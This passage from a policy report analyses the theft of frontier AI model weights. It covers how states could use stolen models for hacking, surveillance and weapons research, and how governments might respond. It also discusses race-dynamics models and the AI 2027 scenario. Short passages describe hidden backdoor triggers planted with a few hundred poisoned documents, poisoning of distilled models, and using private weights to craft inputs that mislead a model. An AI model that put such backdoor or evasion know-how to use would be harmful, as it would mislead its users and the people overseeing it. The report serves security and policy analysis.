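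The thief's self-interest provides some protection against stolen weights spreading further. A state that stole a model to get ahead of its rivals would lose part of its advantage by sharing the weights. It might share them with a close ally, but would have little reason to publish them. Criminals have less reason to keep the weights to themselves because they can sell the same copy many times, although each sale makes the next one less valuable.

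Hardware also slows the spread. Khan's customers had the designs but still needed thousands of precisely made centrifuges, and Libya never got an enrichment plant working. Chips are much easier to obtain, especially by renting. Still, most people who downloaded a leaked frontier model could not run it at home and would have to rely on someone with a suitable server.

Forensic watermarks, hidden marks in the weights that show where a copy came from, may discourage some thieves. Brown, Rivera and colleagues judge them cheap and reasonably robust in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026). A watermark would not make a stolen copy work any worse, but it could expose a state that wanted to deny the theft, though only if somebody obtained the copy to check it.

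A leak does less harm if it happens after freely available models have caught up. If a stolen model is better than the free ones for only four months, the chance that at least one of the ten holders in the example leaks it in that time is about 16%, rather than 40%. After that, a leak adds little to what attackers can already download. A delay also gives defenders time to fix the flaws that the model can find, but they may not do so. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited two months before the WannaCry attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

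The danger lasts longer in biology than in cybersecurity, because people cannot install a fix against a pathogen as they can for a software flaw. A model that can help someone make a dangerous virus will still be able to do so after better models have replaced it.

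## What could armed forces and intelligence services do with a stolen model?

A stolen frontier model would probably help a capable state most with hacking, weapons research and studying American systems built on the same model. All three can start with only a few copies of the model running, so a shortage of chips would hardly limit them. The model would probably help less with mass surveillance, which needs far more computing power and where small models already do much of the work. Nearly all the public evidence concerns China.

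| Use | What China already has | What a stolen frontier model adds | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Skilled hackers, strong open-weight models | Harder targets, some months earlier | Few |
| Sorting intercepted data | Its own language models | Better judgement on difficult material | A dozen to several hundred |
| Surveillance and censorship | Cameras, filters, small specialised models | Little, except as a teacher for small models | Very many |
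| Planning and logistics | Prototypes built on its own models | Perhaps better plans, but this is hard to test | Few to dozens |
| Weapons research | Scientists, test sites, secret data | Help with hard mathematics and code | Few for questions, many for automated research |

### Finding and exploiting software flaws

China can already do much of this without stealing a model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI (also called Zhipu), can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, and Anthropic gave only selected defenders access when it announced the model in April. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but US government testers also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

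A stolen copy of Mythos Preview would therefore help a thief much less now than it would have in April, but a newer model would still give the thief a head start. Britain's AISI found that the best open-weight model in June was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

How much a thief gains from those months depends on who else has the model. Defenders using the original will find many of the same flaws, and those with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000. But they also have to get the flaws fixed, and Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, points out that operators cannot easily shut down or restart some systems to install a fix. Attackers can also work backwards from a published fix to the flaw it repairs, then attack anyone who has not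 installed it. A thief would gain most from a model that defenders do not have yet, which is another reason to target internal models.

The cost of running a stolen model would not stop a state from using it. According to the French AI news site Le Fil IA (2026), Anthropic reports that a smaller version of GLM-5.3 built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.AI's prices. A larger model would cost more per attack, but still very little compared with an intelligence service's budget.

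### Sorting intercepts and watching a population

Intelligence services collect much more than their analysts can read, and a language model can translate it, summarise it and pick out what deserves attention. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* describes Chinese interest in using AI to combine satellite feeds, cyber intelligence and intercepted communications. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025) reports that one state-owned defence institute applied in December 2024 to patent a military language model trained on reports from informants, intercepted signals, satellite images and public sources.

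Summarising intercepted messages takes more chips than hacking, but still a manageable number. Suppose a service intercepts 100 million messages a day and wants a 100-token summary of each, or about 75 words. The model would have to write about 116,000 tokens a second. At the speeds estimated earlier for a model with two trillion parameters, that would take 12 to 480 copies of the model, running on 200 to 7,700 chips. Huawei's Horinger data centre could easily run that many.

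To monitor a population of a billion people who each send 50 messages a day, a state would have to process 500 times as much text. Summarising it all would take between 100,000 and 3.9 million chips. The state would do better to use small models to flag suspicious messages and send only the difficult ones to the stolen model. It could also use the stolen model to train better small models.

Many surveillance tasks do not require a language model. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) sent to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. Some were for cameras that recognise masked faces, storage for five million faces, or the ability to track 350 vehicles at once. Specialised vision systems do these jobs, and stolen language-model weights would not improve them much.

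In a more worrying request, the PLA sought AI to test the strength of encryption methods, apparently including one that the Japanese government used until 2013. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA may hope to read old messages it has stored. This task suits a few copies of a model that is very good at mathematics, which is where the free models are furthest behind.

### Planning, logistics and weapons research

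The PLA wants AI to help its commanders make decisions, partly to compensate for what it sees as weaknesses in its officer corps. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for software to predict social unrest and for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. A stolen model could draft plans, look for gaps in supply and suggest how an opponent might respond, and a few dozen copies could serve a large staff.

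But the quality of a plan depends on the data behind it, and an American model contains little information about China's own fuel stocks, equipment or training. The PLA would have to supply all of that, as it would for a Chinese model. It would also struggle to tell whether the stolen model's plans were better than a Chinese model's, because it could not test them in a real war beforehand, the way a hacker can test an attack on a copy of the target.

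A stolen model could help weapons researchers considerably with mathematics and code. A weapons laboratory cannot safely send a secret missile design to an American company's servers, but it can share anything it likes with a model running on its own isolated network. The laboratory still needs test sites, factories and practical experience. Lohn warns, however, that companies are now recording their engineers' experience for AI agents to use, and hackers can steal those records too.

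### How the Chinese military has used American models

Chinese military researchers have been adapting American models for years. Taipei Times (2024) reported on ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Six researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, built it by fine-tuning Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model from Meta. The licence banned military use and espionage, but Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* notes that Meta had few ways to enforce the ban once the weights were public. A thief would have even less reason to follow the licence. According to Haver, however, the researchers warned that language models made up too much to be used directly for open-source intelligence.

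More recent work uses distillation. Baptista's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. A follow-up, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), covers more than 300 documents from Chinese institutions of all kinds. The full text of Baptista's story, carried by MyJoyOnline, includes an experiment by PLA Unit 96941, which works on military intelligence and cyber-warfare. The unit considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. It had GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then trained a Chinese model on them that could run entirely inside military networks. With stolen weights, the unit could have run the American model itself on its network instead of training a substitute.

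Researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, similarly used Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for a model that sorts social media posts for monitoring and censorship. Two other projects shrank image-recognition models to fit on drones and other military hardware, but the story does not link either to an American model.

This is good evidence that Chinese military researchers will use American AI when they can get it, but weaker evidence that they need frontier models. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were cheap models, long out of date by 2026, and the researchers mostly wanted small models that they could run themselves. Published papers may also be a poor guide to secret programmes, which would get a stolen model first.

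The PLA can now get strong models in China. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises a November 2026 joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China on the PLA's dealings with Chinese AI companies. The committees found that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force, which is thought to handle signals intelligence and cyber espionage, had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

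Purchasing records show that in July the PLA asked for DeepSeek at a cyber training range, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". A notice in May required that models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax work on a military network with no internet connection. US agencies accuse all four companies of distilling American models, so the PLA may already be benefiting indirectly from American work. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

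They also conclude that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. Their main example is GLM-5.3. They say that in September it matched an American model announced five months earlier. That lag is only slightly shorter than six months, but a model five months behind can now do serious damage.

### Why China has more reason to steal than it used to

Lohn, who leads a research team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 30 April 2026 that China had limited motives to steal AI until recently, and that AI's hacking ability had changed this. In 2025, an AI system from the company XBow had found more software flaws than any human on a leading bug-hunting scoreboard, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had just appeared. Lohn said China would have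 to steal Mythos Preview to find out what it could do, because Anthropic had not released it. AI companies also held lists of thousands of unfixed flaws, which an intruder could steal without taking the weights.

Lohn warned against assuming that China and America have the same goals for AI. He says American companies are racing to build the most capable AI regardless of cost, hoping for systems that can replace much of the workforce and improve themselves. China is racing to get its AI widely used, by offering free models that are good enough for most purposes and cheap to develop. These undercut American companies abroad and reduce the leverage the United States would have as the world's supplier. China also blocks American AI services, and by late April it had bought none of the American chips that Washington had newly allowed it to buy, despite its own shortage. But it also smuggles chips,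 recruits foreign-trained researchers and distils American models, so Lohn calls its incentives to steal American AI "mixed".

Lohn's account of the two races fits companies better than intelligence services. A firm that wants customers in Africa or Southeast Asia may be satisfied with a model six months behind the best, but a cyber unit trying to get into a well-defended network wants the best model it can get, whatever China's industrial strategy is. GLM-5.3 has since reduced the need to steal a model for ordinary hacking. There is still reason to steal one to learn what it can do, and that reason grows stronger as American labs keep more of their best models to themselves.

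Lohn called the idea that AI would greatly increase China's ability to break into networks "more hypothetical than realized" and said attackers were mostly still experimenting. But he wanted Congress to demand assurances that AI developers can protect their technology before giving them public support.

### What a theft would reveal about the victim

Stolen weights would be useful to an intelligence service even if it never used the model against anyone. It could measure what the model can do in hacking or weapons design, and so estimate what American agencies with access to the same model can do. It could also use the model to search its own networks for flaws that those agencies would be likely to find, and fix them.

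A rival state's armed forces or intelligence services could also study how the model fails. With the weights, they could test it in private for as long as they liked, without the developer noticing strange requests and closing their account. They could also calculate how each change to an input affects the output, whereas ordinary users see only the answers. This would make it much easier to find inputs that mislead the model. If an American agency used the same model to sort intelligence or guard a network, the rival could test attacks on its own copy first. Not every attack would work on the agency's version, which might have different training or extra filters.

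A free model, however good, cannot replace a stolen one for this purpose, because the thief wants to learn about a particular American system. One or two copies of the stolen model are enough to study it, and the knowledge stays useful for as long as Americans use that model or its close relatives. Chinese military researchers also recognize the risk of outsiders studying a model. In January, according to MyJoyOnline, a paper from the Army Engineering University proposed ways to stop outsiders from reverse-engineering a model through its public answers.

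### Slow adoption and distrust

Armed forces take time to adopt new software. Most of the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes, and the requests do not show whether the PLA ever used the results. A stolen model would also have to run on the available hardware, which for PLA affiliates includes Huawei chips, according to Taipei Times (2025). A hacking team could start using a stolen model within days, but if building it into a command system takes a year, free models may have overtaken it by the time the system is ready.

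A careful service would also wonder whether the Americans had planted something in the model. Lohn cites research showing that as few as 250 documents in the training data can create a hidden trigger, a phrase that changes how the model behaves. He also mentions the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek's model wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs. Code that leaked from Anthropic included a routine for poisoning models trained to copy its product. Even thorough testing of a stolen model can miss a trigger, because the service does not know which phrase to try.

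Foreign values in a stolen model are a related worry. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) reports that Chinese military commentators argued in 2023 that Western models could subtly influence their users because the models learned from data that reflects Western politics. Chinese rules require public AI services to reflect "socialist core values". For intelligence work, however, the difference in values could be a reason to prefer the American model. Haver warns that models built to conform to Party ideology may make the PLA's analysis less objective. An analyst trying to predict what Washington will do might do better with a model that wasn't trained to conform to that ideology.

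Chinese military researchers have used Llama, GPT-3.5 and Claude despite distrust of foreign technology. A stolen copy would also remove one common objection to such technology, because the Americans could not switch it off in a crisis. Distrust would probably still affect how a service used the model. Running it on an isolated network would prevent it from leaking secrets, but it could still give bad advice. It would be safest to use for work that people can check before relying on it, such as building a cyberattack and trying it on a test machine. A commander could not check its output this way when using it to choose targets or judge whether an enemy was about to strike.

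## How might governments respond to a detected theft?

A government could respond to a theft with prosecutions, sanctions, export restrictions, cyberattacks, sabotage or military force. These might punish the thief or slow its use of the model, but none of them would get the weights back. The victim would first have to notice the theft and work out who was behind it, and by then freely available models might have caught up with the stolen one.

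### Detection and blame

In 2020, Russian spies gained access to several US government agencies by hiding malicious code in updates from the American software company SolarWinds. The updates went out from March, but nobody raised the alarm until December, and the US government did not formally blame Russia's foreign intelligence service until April 2021. That delay of about 13 months is longer than any current estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. A theft of weights might be discovered sooner, because terabytes of data are harder to move unnoticed.

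Attackers can also frame somebody else. The malware that disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code that pointed to North Korea, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers. After a theft from a frontier lab, investigators might also have to rule out the possibility that one of the lab's own models was responsible.

Even when investigators know who took the files, they may struggle to show that a government was involved. In 2024, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with two companies in China. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that a jury convicted Ding in January of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. A judge then dismissed the espionage charges, which require proof that the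 thief intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would, and imposed a 12-month sentence. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal.

A government that is fairly sure who stole a model may still do little. In 2015, US officials discovered that hackers had taken background-check records on more than 21 million people from a federal agency. The director of national intelligence called China the leading suspect and admitted that American spies would have done the same given the chance. The US government never formally retaliated. Governments tend to tolerate spying on each other more than the theft of commercial secrets, and stealing a frontier model could count as either.

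### Charges, sanctions and export rules

Indictments are the mildest formal response. In 2014, the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial. An indictment can still put evidence on the record and stop the accused from travelling. The threat of sanctions probably did more, since it came just before China committed in 2015 not to steal commercial secrets by hacking.

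The United States now has a law written to sanction trade-secret theft, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the law's first use, in February 2026, against a Russian broker called Operation Zero, its owner and an affiliated company. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), an employee of an American defence contractor had stolen eight "zero-day exploits", or ways of using software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, between 2022 and 2025.

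Stolen exploits, like stolen weights, are dangerous files that a thief can copy and sell. But a victim who learns that an exploit was stolen can tell the software's maker, and a fix makes the stolen copy much less useful, whereas no fix would stop a stolen model from working.

The second known use of the law concerned AI. On 19 October, OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) announced sanctions that ABC News links to the Ding case. They cover Ding's start-up, an incubator that had invested in it and three related companies. Beijing responded by promising unspecified "necessary measures". The sanctions came more than two years after the charges, so they could hardly have affected how anyone used the stolen files in the first months.

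### The 2026 dispute over distillation

The dispute over distillation suggests how the US and Chinese governments might behave after a theft. In June, an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers can sell to listed companies. The administration held off on listing them to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

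The accusations became more public in July. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a top White House official accused Moonshot of secretly using Claude Fable to build Kimi K3. Other officials threatened investigations and sanctions. China's commerce ministry called this "AI hegemony" and promised to take all necessary measures, according to *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (Global Times, 2026).

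In September, after the American agencies published their advisory, the ministry defended distillation as a common practice, saying that American companies also use it on Chinese models. It warned that China would "surely take resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies over distillation, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

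By mid-October, Washington had not put anyone on the Entity List for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). It did order civilian federal agencies to stop using Chinese AI. *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Beijing protested and also asked the United States to make good use of the two countries' new AI dialogue. November's rule on renting chips abroad is the measure most likely to hurt the accused companies, but it applies to Chinese companies in general.

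Some lawyers want a tougher response. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes three steps:

1. Put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, for which the government needs only "reasonable cause" based on specific facts.
2. Declare a national emergency over the taking of American AI capabilities. The president could then bar American cloud companies from renting the three firms computing power for training, and sanction the individuals who ran the campaigns.
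3. If the companies carry on, block all dealings with them and threaten foreign cloud providers that keep serving them.

At each step, Washington would tell the companies what they must do to have the penalties lifted. The essay concedes that listed Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks to get around restrictions. It also warns that China could retaliate by withholding critical minerals, and that the United States has almost no domestic capacity to separate heavy rare earths.

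This approach suits distillation, which a company has to repeat to benefit from each new model and can therefore stop. It might also discourage repeated thefts of weights. But a thief that has already taken one model can promise never to steal another and still keep its copy.

A proven theft of weights would probably bring a harsher American response than distillation has so far. China could not defend breaking into a lab as normal commercial practice, though it could deny doing it. But the restraint in June suggests that the response would depend on both the evidence and trade relations at the time.

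### Cyberattacks, sabotage and force

The United States has used cyberattacks as retaliation. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, US Cyber Command reportedly disabled Iranian computer systems that controlled missile launches. A similar attack on a thief's data centre might interrupt its work for days or weeks.

Sabotage can do more lasting damage. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Chips can also be replaced, but a country under export controls would find it harder to replace them in large numbers.

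A government could also respond with force. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and, in 2019, a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. The 1981 raid destroyed the reactor, but Iraq then pursued nuclear weapons in a larger and more secret programme. China, unlike Iraq or Hamas, has nuclear weapons, and an American strike on a data centre there would risk a war that did far more harm than the loss of a model that will be out of date within a year.

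Like export controls, attacks on chips would mainly limit uses of a stolen model that require running thousands of copies at once. They would do little to prevent its use for hacking or weapons research. A government responding to a theft might delete the weights from one site, but it could not know whether it had found every copy.

### The theft in AI 2027

The best-known account of a theft and its aftermath is fictional. In AI 2027, published in April 2025, "OpenBrain" is the leading American company and "DeepCent" is its Chinese rival. By mid-2026, Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal a model but might get only one chance, so its leaders pass up OpenBrain's Agent-1 and wait for something better. In January 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2, which it keeps for internal use and which triples the pace of its work on better methods.

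OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the US government in February. The president decides against nationalising the company and adds security requirements to its defence contract, but these come too late to prevent the theft. Early one morning, an AI system that monitors traffic detects an unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House. The theft shows unmistakable signs of a state operation. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails.

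In the fictional scenario AI 2027, China steals the weights of Agent-2, a model built by the US company OpenBrain. The US government responds by putting military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team. The president also authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, China's leading AI company, but China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power into an isolated zone, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan while DeepCent hurries to get Agent-2 running.

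Over the next few months, OpenBrain's staff have to get security clearances. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people sympathetic to AI safety. One spy remains until August. By then, DeepCent is two months behind and progressing half as fast as OpenBrain, mainly because it lacks chips. The Pentagon is drawing up plans to strike Chinese data centres, hawks in Beijing want action against Taiwan, and American diplomats have dismissed Chinese interest in an arms control treaty.

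The theft directly causes the cyberattacks, the troop movements and the tighter security. The strike plans result more from how fast AI is improving by August, and might well have followed without the theft.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* is a variant of this scenario in which several American companies are close to the frontier and China again steals Agent-2. Because the same group wrote both scenarios, the second adds little evidence that events would go this way.

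### The forecast behind the story

Dean assumes that OpenBrain reaches SL3 for its weights by the end of 2026, and that moving from SL3 to SL5 takes about 12 months of top-priority government effort. Dean expects China to reach SL5 a few months earlier, because its project is on one site and it starts sooner. Dean also expects the US government to learn of the theft within a month. The scenario is more optimistic, because the monitoring system notices the transfer immediately.

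Some of these assumptions draw on polls at two security workshops, in November 2024 and January 2025.

| Question | Answer | People polled |
|---|---|---|
| Will a state probably steal a frontier model's weights from a US company before 2030? | 78% agreed, 7% disagreed | 27 |
| Would a company reach SL5 only with legal pressure and government help? | 63% agreed, 19% disagreed | 27 |
| Could a US government that put AI security first reach SL5 in under six months? | 22% agreed, 56% disagreed | 27 |
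| If a state steals weights in 2027, will Washington know within a month? | 46.9% chance | 10 |
| If Washington learns that China stole a model that solves every problem in a standard hacking test, will it urgently raise security to SL5 within six months? | 32.8% chance | 10 |

In the fourth answer, the people polled rated quick detection slightly less likely than not. Dean raised the figure because the government is more involved in the scenario. Multiplying the last two answers gives about a 15% chance that the US government would both find out within a month and respond with an urgent push to SL5. This estimate is rough because the two questions describe slightly different thefts. With ten people, one person moving from 10% to 90% would also shift an average by eight points. The few security specialists polled gave their answers almost two years ago, before AI systems were breaking into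 companies on their own.

AI 2027 does not include a second theft, of Agent-3 or Agent-4, but one of its authors has since said that one was very plausible and that leaving it out was a toss-up. The main reasons were that the United States could quickly make another theft slower and harder, and that China had less to gain because it was only two or three months behind. The second reason is sound if DeepCent can keep up, but by August its gap with OpenBrain was likely to grow. A reader who commented on the draft thought China would probably have stolen at least part of a later model.

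### How the dates compare with events

When it was published, *AI 2027* called 2027 the most likely year for the most advanced AI, but the median forecasts were later. In July 2025, the median for a superhuman AI coder was moved back by 1.5 years. So far, 2026 has been fairly close to the original scenario in some respects.

| | AI 2027 or its security forecast | As of 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
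| Speed of research | Methods improve twice as fast by December 2026 | Overall progress at Anthropic about twice as fast as before |
| China's lag | About six months | Three to ten months, depending on the measure |
| China's national project | Begins in mid-2026 | No sign of pooling on that scale |
| Security at the leading US lab | SL3 by December 2026 | The more careful labs are aiming for about SL3 |
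| Theft of a frontier model | February 2027 | None publicly confirmed |

The scenario differs most from late 2026 in where China's computing power is. In the scenario, American retaliation fails because China has gathered much of its computing power in one protected zone. In late 2026, Chinese developers are still competing for chips and renting them abroad, so American cyberattacks might do more damage than in the story, although they would have to hit more places.

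### What wargames can add

AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. In the AI Futures Project's games, players take roles such as the American and Chinese governments, the leading companies and the AI systems, and announce their moves as the clock advances a few months at a time. The published scenario follows one path, so it does not show how often players responded to a theft with cyberattacks, with talks or not at all.

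In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play senior American officials who have to advise the president after an emergency involving very advanced AI. In one exercise, built around a wave of cyberattacks, players' preferred response depended heavily on whether they blamed another state or an AI acting on its own. A theft would raise the same problem, and officials would have to choose a response before they were sure who was responsible.

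Games like these are good at revealing what governments haven't planned, such as who would call Beijing and what evidence they could share. They are a poor way to estimate probabilities, because the designers decide what has happened and how well an attack works, and a player who orders a strike on a data centre faces no real consequences.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Sabotage is also the basis of a wider theory of deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival gain lasting dominance through AI. If one state tried, others would sabotage its project, first with covert cyberattacks on training and, if those failed, with attacks on its data centres. This threat should deter each state from trying. They call this Mutual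 Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation fairly well. To make deterrence more stable, they suggest that states build data centres away from cities and spell out how they would escalate.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a threat to sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance, so it would not deter an ordinary theft. It could apply after the theft if the thief or the victim began using the model for a rapid burst of automated research, which is also the use most vulnerable to sabotage.

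The threat might not be equally strong on both sides. Participants in one workshop poll estimated that sabotage would add a month to the American lead within three months only if the American AI could handle hacking tasks about 23 times as long as the Chinese one could. Dean projects that by December 2027 American sabotage would slow China's research by 40%, while Chinese sabotage would slow America's by only 5%. If those guesses are roughly right, the lagging country could not rely on cyberattacks to stop the leader. It would have to threaten physical attacks, which would be less credible because such attacks are riskier to carry out. A theft could make the threat more equal by giving the lagging country a better hacking model.

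The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in 2025 that rivals cannot observe enough for this kind of deterrence to work. Satellites can find a data centre but can't see a new training method inside it. A state could miss a real breakthrough until it was too late, or attack over a false alarm. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence does not require perfect information. Foreign intelligence services can get at the many employees and internal messages of a large AI project.

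The reply is convincing about whether a big project exists, but less so about how close it is to a breakthrough. Even METR's evaluators, working inside Anthropic with its cooperation, could give only a wide range for the speed-up there. A foreign agency working from stolen messages might know that a rival's research was accelerating, but would struggle to tell whether it was time for sabotage.

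## Does the expectation of theft speed up or calm a race?

The expectation of theft could speed up a race or calm it, because it has three effects. It lowers the reward for getting ahead, which should discourage spending on research. It makes the race closer, which gives both sides more reason to cut corners on safety. It also changes what rivals know about each other, which can calm exaggerated fears or reveal to two rivals that they are nearly level.

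If the model can do much of the work of AI research, how close the competitors are probably matters most, and the prospect of theft makes the race faster and more dangerous. The evidence for this is thin. No theft has been publicly confirmed, so the evidence consists of formal models, one experiment and a good deal of informal argument.

### A race in which teams can skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides the simplest useful model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions.

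The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care whose AI works, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities. Let Δ be the leader's advantage over the runner-up, and let s be the leader's safety level. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win would give it s(1 − e). It holds back only if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the most cautious the leader can afford to be is

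s = Δ/e

or 1 if Δ is larger than e. A bigger lead allows more caution, and greater enmity allows less.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk of disaster when teams know less. The table gives their formulas for n teams and two examples with two teams. The formulas hold when μ is between e and en.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
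| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 1 − μ/(en) | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] | 33% | 56% |
| Everybody's | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] | 42% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, while a team that knows everyone's takes risks when the race is close. Spying moves rivals towards knowing everyone's capability. Even in this very simple model, that can either raise the risk, as in the first example, or lower it, as in the second.

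### What happens as more leaks

The model does not include theft, but we can add it. Suppose the runner-up steals enough to close a fraction ℓ of the gap. The leader's advantage then falls from Δ to (1 − ℓ)Δ, and the risk of disaster becomes 1 − (1 − ℓ)Δ/e. The table uses an initial advantage of Δ = 0.6.

| Share of the gap that leaks (ℓ) | Risk at high enmity (e = 0.8) | Risk at lower enmity (e = 0.4) |
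|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0% |
| 25% | 44% | 0% |
| 50% | 63% | 25% |
| 75% | 81% | 63% |

When enmity is lower, the leader starts with a bigger advantage than it needs, so a little leakage does no harm. Beyond that point, each leak makes the race more dangerous. The fear of theft can have much the same effect as theft itself, because the leader must choose its precautions before it knows whether a theft has occurred.

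This result assumes that cutting safety always increases speed and that the team with the highest score always wins. It also treats capability as a matter of luck, so nobody can respond to expected theft by spending less on research. Enmity is fixed too, which may be the most questionable assumption. If the loser of a race could steal the winner's system soon afterwards, losing would be less bad for it, which is equivalent to a lower e. The risk depends only on the ratio Δ/e, so it doesn't change if the prospect of theft halves both the gap and e. In the table, the risk is 25% when half the gap leaks and e = 0.4, the same as when nothing leaks and e = 0.8.

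In this model, whether expecting theft is dangerous therefore depends on when rivals think it will happen. Theft before the decisive AI model exists makes the race closer. Theft afterwards makes the prize less exclusive, which should make both sides more careful, provided the loser gets its copy before the winner can use the original to shut it out.

### When the leader can lose

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop the assumption that the better team always wins. Two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂, where performance is again capability minus safety. State 1 wins with probability

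exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

The number m is the race's decisiveness. With a performance advantage of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time if m = 1, 65% if m = 6 and 99% if m = 50. When m is low, luck matters so much that cutting corners hardly improves a state's chances.

They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also compare races in which states know only their own capability with races in which both capabilities are public, perhaps because espionage has made secrets impossible to keep. Public knowledge is riskier only when decisiveness is high, above about m = 6 in their main example. Below that, the benefit of learning that a rival is far behind outweighs the danger of learning that it is close.

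Nobody knows how decisive an AI race would be. If the first developer to automate AI research then improves much faster than everyone else, a small advantage could settle the outcome, and m would be high. If progress comes mostly from chips and steady engineering, a developer that is slightly behind still has a good chance of winning. The assumption that a small head start can grow into a huge one makes people most worried about theft, and it also makes espionage look most dangerous in this model.

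Whether closing the gap between rivals raises the risk may depend on how hostile they are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, which a theft could let it do. But Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of that work as finding that, between bitter enemies, a larger gap brings more risk. In that case, a theft that closed the gap might make the laggard less desperate.

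*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little evidence about how real people behave. Participants who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. If governments behave similarly, a theft could calm the thief and alarm the victim, though a simple game is weak evidence about governments.

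### A follower that learns from the leader

Some 2026 models include leakage directly. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower's capability grows each month by

R + δ(F − F_B)

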